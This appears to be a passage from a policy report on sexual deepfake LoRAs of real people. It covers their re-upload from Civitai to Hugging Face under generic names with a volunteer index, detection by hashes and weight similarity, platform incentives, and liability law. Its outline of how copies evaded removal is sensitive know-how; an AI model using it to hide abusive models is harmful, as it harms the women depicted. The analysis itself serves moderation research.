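Users had warning of the ban. 404 Media reported that Civitai had already stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and had made it harder to find. In early May, Civitai indicated that payment processors were forcing further changes, and users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord. Civitai then lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were to stop on 23 May. When the company announced the ban that month, it gave uploaders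 "a short period of time" before it would delete their models, and users sped up their archiving.

Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. The volunteers uploaded their copies to Hugging Face, some using a program that transferred Civitai models in batches. That summer, 404 Media found over 5,000 of the deleted models there. The Discord channel still had hundreds of members, who were tracking down more of the models.

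Because the copies had names like "Test model", nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a woman's name. The volunteers therefore ran an index on a separate website. Visitors could search it by a model's name, its old Civitai address or the SHA-256 hash of its file. The index returned a page with the model's real name, sample images and links to one or more copies on Hugging Face.

404 Media's reporter found the copies through the same index. Wagner and Cetinic, who had collected Civitai's catalogue before the ban, supplied a spreadsheet with the name, old address and hash of each deleted model. The reporter looked these up in the index and followed the links to the nameless copies.

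The 5,000 copies amount to about a tenth of the deleted models, but the share that survived may be higher because the reporter could find only models that the volunteers had indexed. People may have kept others on their own computers or shared them elsewhere.

### What made the return easy

Civitai's notice period was fair to uploaders who had followed the old rules, but it also gave everyone else time to copy the files. Two of the models that resurfaced depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people may have good reasons to mock. Still, Civitai could have disabled public downloads on the day it announced the ban and let uploaders retrieve only their own models.

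Copying the models was easy. Even if each LoRA took up 100 megabytes, 5,000 of them would fit on a single 500-gigabyte drive. Making the copies usable was harder and took an organised group and an index, since a file called "LORA" is useless to a stranger who doesn't know whom it depicts. Hugging Face could not delete the index, and if it deleted one copy, the volunteers could link to another.

Hugging Face could also have checked its files against a list of the models Civitai had deleted. Civitai identified its models by their hashes, so it had an exact list. Nothing in 404 Media's account suggests that either company proposed this. Even with the list, Hugging Face would have had to decide whether to remove the matching models, because its content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people.

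### Blocking exact copies

A hub can use file hashes to refuse banned models at upload, as Civitai already does with models that can produce CSAM. Nobody has to open the model or judge it again, and false alarms are practically impossible because two different files almost never have the same SHA-256 hash.

Hash matching would work at Hugging Face's scale. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models more cheaply, compared the hashes of 5.6 million model files on the site and found about 1.18 million exact duplicates. About a third of all repositories contained at least one. Most of the duplicates are presumably harmless copies of popular models, but they show that people often re-upload files without changing them. A hash list would catch a banned model re-uploaded this way.

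A hash list misses altered copies because any change to a file changes its hash. A hub could catch some of these copies by hashing each grid of weights separately, since *ZipLLM* found that slightly different versions of a model often share whole grids. This fails if every grid has changed even slightly, as happens when someone saves the model with less precise numbers.

### Comparing the weights

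To recognise altered copies, a hub would have to measure how similar the weights are. One common measure treats the weights of two models as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The result is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for models trained separately, even if they have the same design. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's.

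*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that does this for language models. The tool reads samples from the same positions in every model, so it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

The tool combines this score with three other measures and reports a match if the estimated probability is at least 90%. In a test on models with documented parents, it identified the right parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir left two difficult models out of the scoring. The tool found no match for one, which had extra layers, and its result for the other, a compressed copy, was inconclusive.

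A hub would need much stronger evidence than 107 comparisons without an error. The true rate of false matches could still be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. If a hub checked every upload against 50,000 banned models, it would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless uploads even if only one comparison in a million gave a false match.

The 107 comparisons excluded related models, which are harder to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir note that fine-tunes of the same base model often have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, so a harmless fine-tune of Stable Diffusion would probably look almost identical to a banned one. The hub could subtract the base model's weights and compare only what each fine-tune changed, because these changes are nearly unrelated between separate training runs. A LoRA already stores only the changes, so LoRAs should be easier to compare.

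*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested seven methods on models whose ancestry the researchers knew because they had made the derivatives themselves, for example by further training or compression. Three methods that compared weights scored every related pair higher than any unrelated pair, both on small test networks and on the language model GPT-2. When the researchers tried their own method on public models, three known derivatives of Meta's language model Llama 2 scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while seven independent models scored almost exactly 0. A hub that required a score of 0.9 would have missed one derivative. A threshold of 0.1 would have caught all three without a false match, but ten models are too few to settle on a threshold.

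Weight samples can also reveal what went into a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the merged model's samples are about the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model, the x values are samples from the possible parents, and the α values are their shares. In one merge of three language models, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were so similar.

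This works only if the banned model is among the candidates. A hub could keep a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes for each banned model and delete the model itself.

Most of these results come from language models, and performance on image LoRAs could differ. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) extended such tests to Stable Diffusion, but left out one competing method because it needed too much storage. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that disguising a model can defeat most of their measures.

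### LoRAs that somebody trains again

A new LoRA trained on the same photographs isn't derived from the deleted file, so a search for derivatives will miss it. To detect it, the hub would have to work out what the LoRA can generate. For CSAM, the hub must do this without generating any images, since that could itself be a crime.

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to judge whether a LoRA's training pictures were harmful without producing an image. The method attaches the LoRA to its base model, feeds in random noise and records the model's internal activity, which a classifier uses to make the judgement. The paper reports that the method reliably detects both pornographic LoRAs and LoRAs made for CSAM, the latter tested through organisations authorised to hold them. Classifiers that used the weights directly sometimes scored higher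 in the tests, but partly because they recognised the dataset a LoRA came from rather than the kind of content.

Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way to detect LoRAs that generate CSAM from their weights, without running the model (*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, 2026). In the simplest case, the LoRA's correction to a layer is ΔW = γwaᵀ. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the correction, w is the direction in which it pushes the output, and γ is its strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers w whatever the strength. Africa and colleagues used these directions to train a classifier.

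They tested it on 957 harmless LoRAs in seven categories, such as birds, textures and human faces. On average, a LoRA from a given category had a 97.6% chance of scoring higher for that category than a LoRA from another one. For LoRAs trained on the faces of children, youths or adults, the figure was 99.3%. The tests show that the weights reveal the kind of subject, but recognising a particular woman among thousands would be much harder. The tests also used age as a stand-in for CSAM, so they don't show how often the method would wrongly flag LoRAs on a real hub. A moderator also could not check a CSAM flag by generating a picture.

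| How the model returns | File hash | Similar weights | What the LoRA learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Caught | Caught | Kind of subject only |
| Same weights, less precise numbers | Missed | Usually caught | Kind of subject only |
| Merged into another model | Missed | Sometimes caught | Not designed for this |
| Trained again on the same pictures | Missed | Missed | Kind of subject only |

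### How forums keep the tools in circulation

Even if every hub used these checks, people could share models elsewhere. The forum study that counted 156 LoRAs of 141 women on 4chan examined how this works. Butler and five co-authors, led by Bernardo Medeiros and Malvika Jadhav, collected 813 threads from between 9 June and 21 November 2025 in one 4chan community. They labelled 400 posts by hand and used software to label the rest. On 200 further posts, the software was good at recognising the tools people mentioned (an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect) but weaker on what they were doing, such as asking or sharing (0.68).

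About 12% of the posts mentioned at least one tool or other resource, most often LoRAs (13,834 mentions). The 156 LoRAs were available through torrents, which let users download files from each other's computers, so no single host could delete them. Users reposted written guides containing the torrent links whenever a new thread began. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their paper, so this kind of sharing isn't permanent.

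Mentions of such resources rose briefly in July and August, and Butler and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed sharing onto 4chan. But their data start after the ban, so they can't show how much people shared before it. A user's post from July is better evidence of the ban's effect. The user couldn't find LoRAs of two women and wrote that the community had needed to make new private LoRAs since the ban. The ban had made some models harder to get, at least for this user.

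Forum users also replace lost files by teaching others to make new ones. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 started sharing images after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them (56.3%) had previously interacted with someone who gave instructions. University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* misreports this figure as the share of instructors who had helped others advance. The study doesn't establish that instruction led users to start sharing images, because it doesn't report how many users who never shared images had also interacted with instructors.

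The same researchers found that commercial undressing apps were more prominent on Reddit. Of 78,308 submissions to six Reddit forums, 3,683 mentioned such an app. Two-thirds of those contained a referral link, which typically earned credits for the poster. Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply in October 2025, after it changed its terms to let it cancel rewards, although some users moved to other apps.

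### Datasets that anyone can collect again

A removed dataset can return even if nobody kept a copy, as long as its source is still public. In November 2024, a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of one million posts from the social network Bluesky, but soon withdrew it when users objected. Within about a week, other people had published several larger collections, including one with almost 300 million posts. These were new collections, so blocking the original file's hash would not have stopped them. The removal may not have prompted them, because the public argument had also drawn attention to how easily anyone could collect the posts.

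In 2025, a user uploaded a dataset of about 12.6 million works from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own to Hugging Face. The non-profit that runs the archive sent a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled access. The uploader contested the notice and reportedly put the data on other sites as well. One person was enough to bring this dataset back, whereas an organised group moved the Civitai models.

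### Does removal help if copies survive?

Deepfake communities have moved before. After Reddit banned its deepfake forum, many members went to the website MrDeepFakes, according to Ding and colleagues. MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery.

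Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B, in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They compared each section with sexual deepfakes to a weighted combination of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that the combined activity matched the deepfake section's activity before the two events, and treated any later gap as the effect of the events.

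| Section | Change in posts per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |

The researchers ran the same test on the comparison sections, and the first three increases were larger, relative to earlier fluctuations, than the changes in any of those sections. The p-value for 4chan could not have been lower than 0.10 because the test included only ten sections. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

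The study is good evidence that sexual deepfakes didn't go away, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increases. Activity on site A began to rise in March, before either event. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, so its former users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on site A unless they became far more active. AI tools were also improving in 2025. That would have increased posting in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison, so the estimates may include some of that growth.

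Removing a model from a hub may work better than closing a forum, because it takes away a tool that many people could use easily. By Hawkins and colleagues' count, users downloaded Civitai's "Celebrity" models roughly 20,000 times a day up to December 2024. The ban ended those downloads from Civitai. No one has published download figures for the copies, but Hugging Face displays recent downloads for each model, so researchers could compare downloads of the 5,000 copies that 404 Media found with the earlier downloads from Civitai.

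The copies are also much harder to find and use. On Civitai, casual visitors could search for an actress and see sample images. After the ban, they had to know about the volunteers' index, download the LoRA and run it with a suitable checkpoint. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and making images, restricted celebrity models in July 2025, which left even fewer easy options. 404 Media had predicted that Civitai's ban would hamper the making of such images "at least temporarily", which seems right for people who are curious but not very determined.

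People who can't make the images themselves can't easily get them from others. Butler and colleagues found 17,702 posts on 4chan that asked for an image, and their software detected replies that fulfilled only 62 of these requests. The software missed some replies, so the true number is probably higher. Still, losing an easy tool is a real obstacle for someone who would then have to learn a difficult one.

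Removal helps less if an equally easy tool is available, such as an undressing app or an image-editing Space. These tools work on anyone, so deleting LoRAs probably protects celebrities more than it protects private people.

The generic names keep casual users away, but they also hide the models from the women depicted. A woman who searches Hugging Face for her own name won't find the model, so she won't know to report it.

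## What makes a platform act, or wait?

A hub can find a disguised AI model of a woman far more easily than she can, but whether it looks is partly a business decision. Storing one more harmful adapter costs a company almost nothing, and a host has few legal duties over an adapter it hasn't noticed. Journalists, payment companies and politicians have all tried to pressure hosts into acting, with very different results.

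### When searching pays

Suppose a hub's managers care only about money. Searching for harmful files then pays if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average:

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the cost of searching for a year, L is the loss from a scandal, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a scandal that year without and with the search. In an invented example, searching costs $2 million and lowers the chance from 40% to 10%. If a scandal would cost $5 million, the search saves 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million on average, so the managers would rather take the risk. If a scandal would cost $10 million, the search saves $3 million on average, so they should pay for it. The search is worth paying for when a scandal would cost more than about $6.7 million.

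This calculation excludes the harm to the people depicted. With the $5 million loss, the hub is $500,000 better off not searching, even if the search would have prevented far more than $500,000 worth of harm to the victims.

Outsiders affect this calculation because a scandal usually starts when somebody finds the files. If no journalists or researchers were looking, the chance of a scandal might be only 10%. Even a perfect search would then prevent an expected loss of at most $1 million (10% of $10 million), and the managers would go back to doing nothing. Outside scrutiny therefore gives a hub a reason to search for itself, but it also gives the hub a cheaper option, which is to wait for outsiders to report files and then delete them.

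No hub appears to have published the cost of searching for harmful models, which depends on how closely staff check each one. Between August 2023 and July 2026, Hugging Face gained roughly 2,400 models a day. Five people working eight-hour days could spend a minute on each new model's page. Loading and running every new model for ten minutes would take 50 people working the same hours, seven days a week.

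Nobody needs to run every speech recogniser, though. For image-editing Spaces, Bouchaud and Faddoul point out that free programs already exist for both halves of their test, such as ArcFace for comparing faces and NudeNet for detecting nudity. (NudeNet shares its name and origin with the dataset in which the Canadian centre found abuse images, so a careful hub might prefer another detector.)

The desire to grow and stay open also discourages platforms from searching for harmful models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September that the company had agreed to buy the hub. He said the site had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder. Stan says the AI industry treats Hugging Face as "neutral plumbing". That reputation attracts uploads, and checks that delayed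 or rejected uploads could damage it.

But the openness Huang promised is about developers' choice of models, chips and cloud services. Hugging Face could keep those promises and still delete every tool for digitally undressing strangers. Huang listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but did not mention moderation or sexual images.

### What the law expects of a host

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, largely because it moderated its message boards. Its rival CompuServe, which had not reviewed what appeared on its service, had won a similar case four years earlier. The rulings gave services a legal reason not to look at what their users posted. Congress removed that reason in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

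Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of material someone else provided. It separately protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, even if that material is lawful. Since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, American courts have mostly applied the first protection even when a service knew about a harmful post and left it up. So for most civil claims in the United States, a hub risks little by ignoring a report about a harmful model, and not knowing about the model wouldn't make it legally safer.

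Federal criminal law is an exception, but it too requires platforms to report CSAM to NCMEC only once they know about it, so a hub that never looks for CSAM may never have to report any.

Section 230 also doesn't protect a service from liability for material it helped to create. A stored LoRA comes from the uploader, but it is less clear who creates a fake nude in a Space, because the visitor supplies the photograph, the Space's author supplies the code and Hugging Face may supply the computing power. American courts have not settled how the law applies to such pictures.

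The European rules depend much more on what the host knows. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for material users store with it if it does not actually know the material is illegal. Once it does know, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access. The test is stricter for damages claims, where a host can lose protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 bars any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or look for signs of illegal activity.

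By themselves, these two articles would give a host an incentive not to look for illegal content. Article 7 weakens that incentive. A host does not lose its protection solely because it searches for illegal content on its own initiative, provided it does so "in good faith and in a diligent manner".

| Situation | United States, most civil claims | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The host doesn't know about an illegal file | Protected | Protected |
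| Somebody reports the file, and the host leaves it up | Usually still protected | Protection ends |
| The host finds the file itself and leaves it up | Usually still protected | Protection ends |
| The host finds the file itself and quickly removes it | Protected | Protected |

Article 7 solves only part of the problem, because a hub that searches and finds an illegal file knows about it and has to act. If its software flags 10,000 files and nobody has time to review them, the hub may be in a weaker legal position than a rival that never ran the software.

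Under the act's preamble, a host does not have actual knowledge merely because it is generally aware that people also store illegal content on its service. A list of addresses could therefore end the host's protection, while a news article about thousands of unnamed models might not. This may help explain why Hugging Face removed some models in July 2025 only after Transformer had sent it a list, although a list is also much easier to act on.

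Both laws work better for pictures than for models. Gorwa and Veale call model hubs "one of the trickiest platform governance challenges seen to date" because models are both content and tools. A fake nude can be illegal in a country where the LoRA that produced it is lawful, and Article 6 then doesn't require the hub to act on a report about the LoRA. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which starts on 2 December 2026, should narrow this gap for tools made to undress people.

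### Civitai and OctoML

On 5 December 2023, 404 Media published its investigation into the sexual images people were making with Civitai's image generator. OctoML, which ran the generator on Amazon's servers, already knew about the problem. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* covers the days that followed.

Civitai added two safeguards the same day. It blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and it began attaching an embedding, a small add-on file, to every request with a mature theme to steer the generator away from drawing children. By that evening it had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. One user wrote on 5 December that they had seen the embedding the night before, so Civitai may have been reacting to the reporters' questions rather than to the article. Either way, the speed suggests that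 technical difficulty had not been the main obstacle.

404 Media tested the celebrity filter two days later. The filter blocked "Taylor Swift nude", but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities.

OctoML went further, first filtering everything it generated for Civitai so strictly that the prompt "woman nude" was refused, and then ending the relationship. Civitai encouraged its users to complain to OctoML and looked for another supplier "who believes in the open source way". By Saturday, four days after the investigation, it had found a potential replacement and told users that sexual images could be back the next day.

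OctoML probably had much less to lose by acting than Civitai did. OctoML could drop one customer to protect its reputation with the others, while Civitai risked losing much of its audience if it imposed a strict filter. One user commented that 90% of the site was not safe for work. Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, had argued that less than 20% of the content was "PG-13 or above", but that looks too low, judging by the image ratings that Wagner and Cetinic collected.

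The exposure led Civitai to quickly change what people could generate on its own site. But it kept hosting models of real people, which anyone could download and run elsewhere without the new filters. Civitai didn't ban those models for another 17 months.

### Payment processors

Civitai announced that ban in May 2025, as it was losing its card processor. According to 404 Media, the company cited pressure from payment processors and new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

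It is hard to separate the law's influence from that of the payment processors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law against publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), took effect as a criminal law in the same month as the ban. But Civitai had already banned content depicting incest and several fetishes, which that law doesn't cover, and this suggests that the processors were behind the ban. 404 Media's later article on the copies at Hugging Face also attributes it to them. The outlet's reporting had made the models notorious and may have drawn the processors' attention to them, but for more than a year it had not led to a ban.

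Unlike a journalist, a card processor can set a date on which a large part of a site's income stops. It can also object to a whole category of content, so the site can't satisfy it by deleting ten listed files. The loss Civitai faced had become very large and close to certain, so almost any cleanup was worth its cost.

This pressure has drawbacks. Payment processors presumably act to protect their own business, and they pushed Civitai to drop legal fetish content as well as models of real people. A processor that cared only about adult content might also ignore a site that hosted abusive models under harmless names.

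Payment processors probably have less power over Hugging Face, which doesn't depend on hobbyists paying to make adult images. Huang says more than 200,000 companies use it. When models deleted from Civitai turned up there, Hugging Face faced bad press but, as far as is publicly known, no threat to its payments.

### The singing Xi Jinping models

In late 2023, Hugging Face removed several models that could generate singing in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. Gorwa and Veale found two of the removals. One of the models had "WinnieThePooh" in its name, after the cartoon bear that people use to mock Xi.

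According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a Hugging Face co-founder personally removed one of the Xi models and gave two reasons. The terms of some underlying software prohibited political uses, and Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. The second reason applies equally to Joe Biden, then the American president, but Hugging Face kept hosting models that did essentially the same thing with his voice.

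Weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China had blocked its site and called the block "regrettable". This gave the company a possible commercial motive for pleasing the Chinese government, but there is no public evidence that Beijing asked for the removals or that Hugging Face was trying to get unblocked. A company that responds mainly to reports can also treat the Xi and Biden models differently by accident, if people complain only about the Xi ones. A search for all models of politicians' voices would have turned up both and forced Hugging Face to apply one rule.

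### What a hub could remove by mistake

The Xi models also show why hubs have good reason to be cautious. Hugging Face used a rule against impersonation without consent, which sounds like protection for vulnerable people, to remove songs impersonating a head of state, at least one of which was evidently a joke. A hub that searches aggressively will make more such mistakes.

Software that scans a large model hub for harmful files can flag far more harmless ones. Suppose a hub has a million files, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the software catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful files and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong. Deleting every flagged file would remove thousands of lawful projects, which might include models that make erotic art of invented people and language models that produce hateful text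 for researchers building filters.

A Civitai community manager warned that OctoML's filter would probably block "perfectly safe images". The filter refused "woman nude", which ruled out nudes of women who don't exist. Even Bouchaud and Semenzin object only to sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented, and software can't determine consent from a file.

A hub can avoid most of these mistakes by having people review the flags before it deletes anything. In the example, reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take about 1,800 hours, or a year's work for one person. Hard cases would take longer, since a reviewer can't always tell a researcher's model from an abuser's. But many of the cases that outsiders have exposed were not hard to judge, such as a tool whose page offers to undress a named politician.

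Despite the millions of files available, *Video Deepfake Abuse* traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos to a small number of models. They include variants of Wan 2.x, a family of open video models from the Chinese company Alibaba. People get these models largely from a few hubs such as Civitai. A hub could therefore check its most popular image and video tools thoroughly and rely on reports for the rest, though it would miss obscure LoRAs of private people.

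### After the July 2026 audit

Bouchaud and Semenzin shared their findings with Hugging Face before publishing on 28 July 2026, and worked some of the company's feedback into their report. Hugging Face then responded in the press. According to Senator Margaret Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee, which summarised *WIRED*'s reporting of that response, the company acknowledged a "gap" in how many developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the issue. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

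According to the first statement, the gap lies with the developers. But Bouchaud and Semenzin found that Hugging Face itself supplied the computing power that some of the undressing Spaces used to make images. The company could require a safety check before providing that support. Developers who refused could still publish their code and run it at their own expense, so the requirement would restrict very little lawful research.

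The claim about filtering is easier to defend. Each Space runs its author's own code, and no single filter could reliably pick out the prompt and the photograph in all of them. Bouchaud and Semenzin announced Bouchaud and Faddoul's prototype on their project page on 5 August. It doesn't refute the claim, because it tests Spaces from outside and doesn't filter requests. But Hugging Face could remove the Spaces that fail the test or require their authors to fix them, and would then have much less to filter. The prototype would still miss Spaces that make nudes of celebrities from a name alone, so Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding software that recognises famous faces.

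Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Delangue for answers by 20 August. She asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public, and how the company handled prompts that broke its rules. On the claim about filtering, she asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried filtering and which technical limits had prevented it. She also asked how a person can tell the company that somebody has used one of its tools to make intimate images of them.

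Two of Hassan's questions could produce new evidence. She asked how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. If the company had found hundreds of these Spaces on its own, the outsiders' share of the discoveries would look much smaller. But Hassan made the request without a subpoena, and no reply appears to be public as of early December 2026.

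Loupia reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to three bodies, including Pharos and Arcom. Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content, can look into individual crimes. Arcom, the French media regulator, oversees online platforms in France under the Digital Services Act.

The third is the European Commission, which directly supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face may be too small for that. Huang counts 18 million users worldwide, although the EU threshold also includes visitors without accounts. If Hugging Face falls below the threshold, national regulators are mainly responsible for supervising it under the act. None of the three bodies appears to have announced a decision.

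The audit didn't stop the sale of the company either. Huang announced the $12.93 billion deal 37 days later. In the invented example, searching starts to pay once a scandal would cost more than $6.7 million, about 0.05% of that price. Even if a real search cost ten times as much, searching would still pay if a scandal lowered the price by 1%. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the audit affected the price. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia will then decide how much Hugging Face spends on searching.

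## What do outside reporters risk, and what do they miss?

As long as Hugging Face leaves much of the searching to outsiders, what it learns depends on what they can safely test and what they choose to look at. A reporter who runs a suspect model may commit a crime, and editors prefer a story about an actress to one about a language model that answers every question.

### Tests that could be a crime

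Reporters tend to have the weakest evidence for the most serious allegations, because gathering stronger evidence can be illegal. Proving what a model does requires running it, and if the model makes CSAM, the result is an illegal picture. The law in most countries has no general exception for journalists trying to expose such a model. When Transformer's reporters found the model of a teenage-looking actress in 2025, they could read its page and trace its preview pictures, but running it could have been a crime.

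Testing models of adults is risky too. In June 2026 Transformer pointed out that creating NCII was a crime in the UK and some American states, but neither country's law yet explicitly banned distributing tools for making it. A British reporter who tested a LoRA of a politician could have broken the law by making one picture, even if the person who uploaded the LoRA had not. AI Forensics avoided this problem by testing image editors on an AI-generated portrait, but a LoRA of a real woman can't be tested that way because it can only produce images of her.

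The group's decoy Spaces carried a different risk because they logged whatever visitors submitted. One visitor uploaded a picture of a clothed girl and asked for her to be naked. If someone had uploaded an actual abuse image, AI Forensics would have had a copy.

### Britain's authorised testers

According to DIGIT, a British technology news site, the same laws stopped developers from testing whether their own models would make CSAM, so the authorities could act only after somebody had made the images.

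In November 2025 the British government proposed a way around this. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) sets out a "technology testing defence" that covers tests for CSAM, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. Making such an image remains an offence, but an authorised tester who makes one during a permitted test has a defence. Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented the proposal to the House of Lords on 27 November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), by the campaign group CARE, says the intended testers are technology companies and child-protection charities.

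The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives the act's start date as 29 June, but sections of such an act can start on different dates. As of early December 2026, no list of authorised testers appears to be public, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the defence yet.

Even when fully working, the defence will probably not cover most reporters and academics. They could still pass a suspicious LoRA to an authorised charity, much as the Stanford team sent suspected images to the Canadian centre. The charity could then run the file and confirm what it makes. But the British defence doesn't protect anyone who runs the test in another country.

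### Terms of service and lawsuits

Websites often forbid users to collect data automatically, and AI companies forbid attempts to produce harmful output. A safety researcher may have to do both, and the companies can respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether the generator would reproduce frames from films.

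In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend people's accounts for testing their models in good faith, and not to sue those testers if they follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. Companies have only partly adopted this proposal. OpenAI widened its existing legal protection to cover academic safety research after seeing a draft. Other companies' promises mostly covered ordinary security flaws, and some companies reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so researchers whose findings would embarrass those companies can't rely much on their promises.

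The proposal suits closed models like ChatGPT better than it suits model hubs, because anyone can download an open model and test it at home without risking the loss of an account. Researchers still depend on a hub's tolerance when they collect its metadata or send test requests to hundreds of Spaces, and no hub appears to have publicly promised to protect people who do this to find harmful uploads. Even if Hugging Face promised not to sue someone who generated CSAM in a test, a prosecutor could still charge them, so researchers testing the worst models need a legal defence like Britain's.

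No model hub appears to have sued a researcher over this kind of work, but in 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts from the site and reported on hate speech there. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech. X appealed. Even a group that wins such a case can spend a large part of its budget on lawyers.

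### Unstable funding and distressing work

In mid-2024, about six months after publishing the LAION-5B study, the Stanford Internet Observatory largely wound down. Its founding director had already stepped aside, and Stanford did not renew the contracts of several staff. Conservative critics had accused the group, which also studied election rumours, of helping the government censor Americans, and it faced lawsuits and congressional inquiries that reportedly cost Stanford millions of dollars. The university denied dismantling the group under outside pressure and said the founding grants were about to run out.

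Neither explanation concerns the quality of the child-safety research, and some of that work continued elsewhere at Stanford after the wind-down. But few groups had the technical skill and legal arrangements to search a dataset like LAION-5B, and this one was vulnerable to a dispute about elections.

Other groups start with no grant. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, funded the first version of its AI model test itself. *Guardrails Under Test*, which reports the results, complains that AI safety donors concentrate on the risk of AI escaping human control and neglect present harms such as terrorism, fraud and child abuse. Tech Against Terrorism would benefit if donors agreed, so this isn't a neutral assessment. Still, a group that has to fund its own pilot may be unable to repeat the test every few months, which is necessary because models change so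 fast.

The material can also harm the people who study it. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist language, warns that repeated exposure to violent or hateful material can cause vicarious trauma, meaning psychological harm from other people's suffering. AI Forensics used Gemma 4 to classify the requests sent to its decoys, partly to spare its staff from reading them. But the fewer requests people read, the less they know about Gemma's mistakes.

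Researchers may also avoid the subject for career reasons. Li, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched 39 of the most cited papers from 2020 to 2025 on deepfake defences for words such as "porn", "nudity" and "undress". They found that 34 papers never mentioned intimate imagery. The other five mentioned it in passing, and none designed a defence for it. Most of the papers were about fraud or political deception, so their tools try to determine whether a picture is fake, which doesn't help a woman whose abusers already label it as fake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weak institutional support and reviewers' discomfort with sexual topics discourage such research. They also advise against entering the field without protection for staff and partners who know about sexual violence.

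### Famous victims and familiar companies

Transformer led its 2025 article with teenage celebrities and its 2026 article with a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. Yet only 3.6% of the requests to AI Forensics' decoys, or about 39 of 1,081, involved recognisable people. Gemma 4 may have missed some minor celebrities, but even if it missed half of the recognisable people, the share would be only about 7%.

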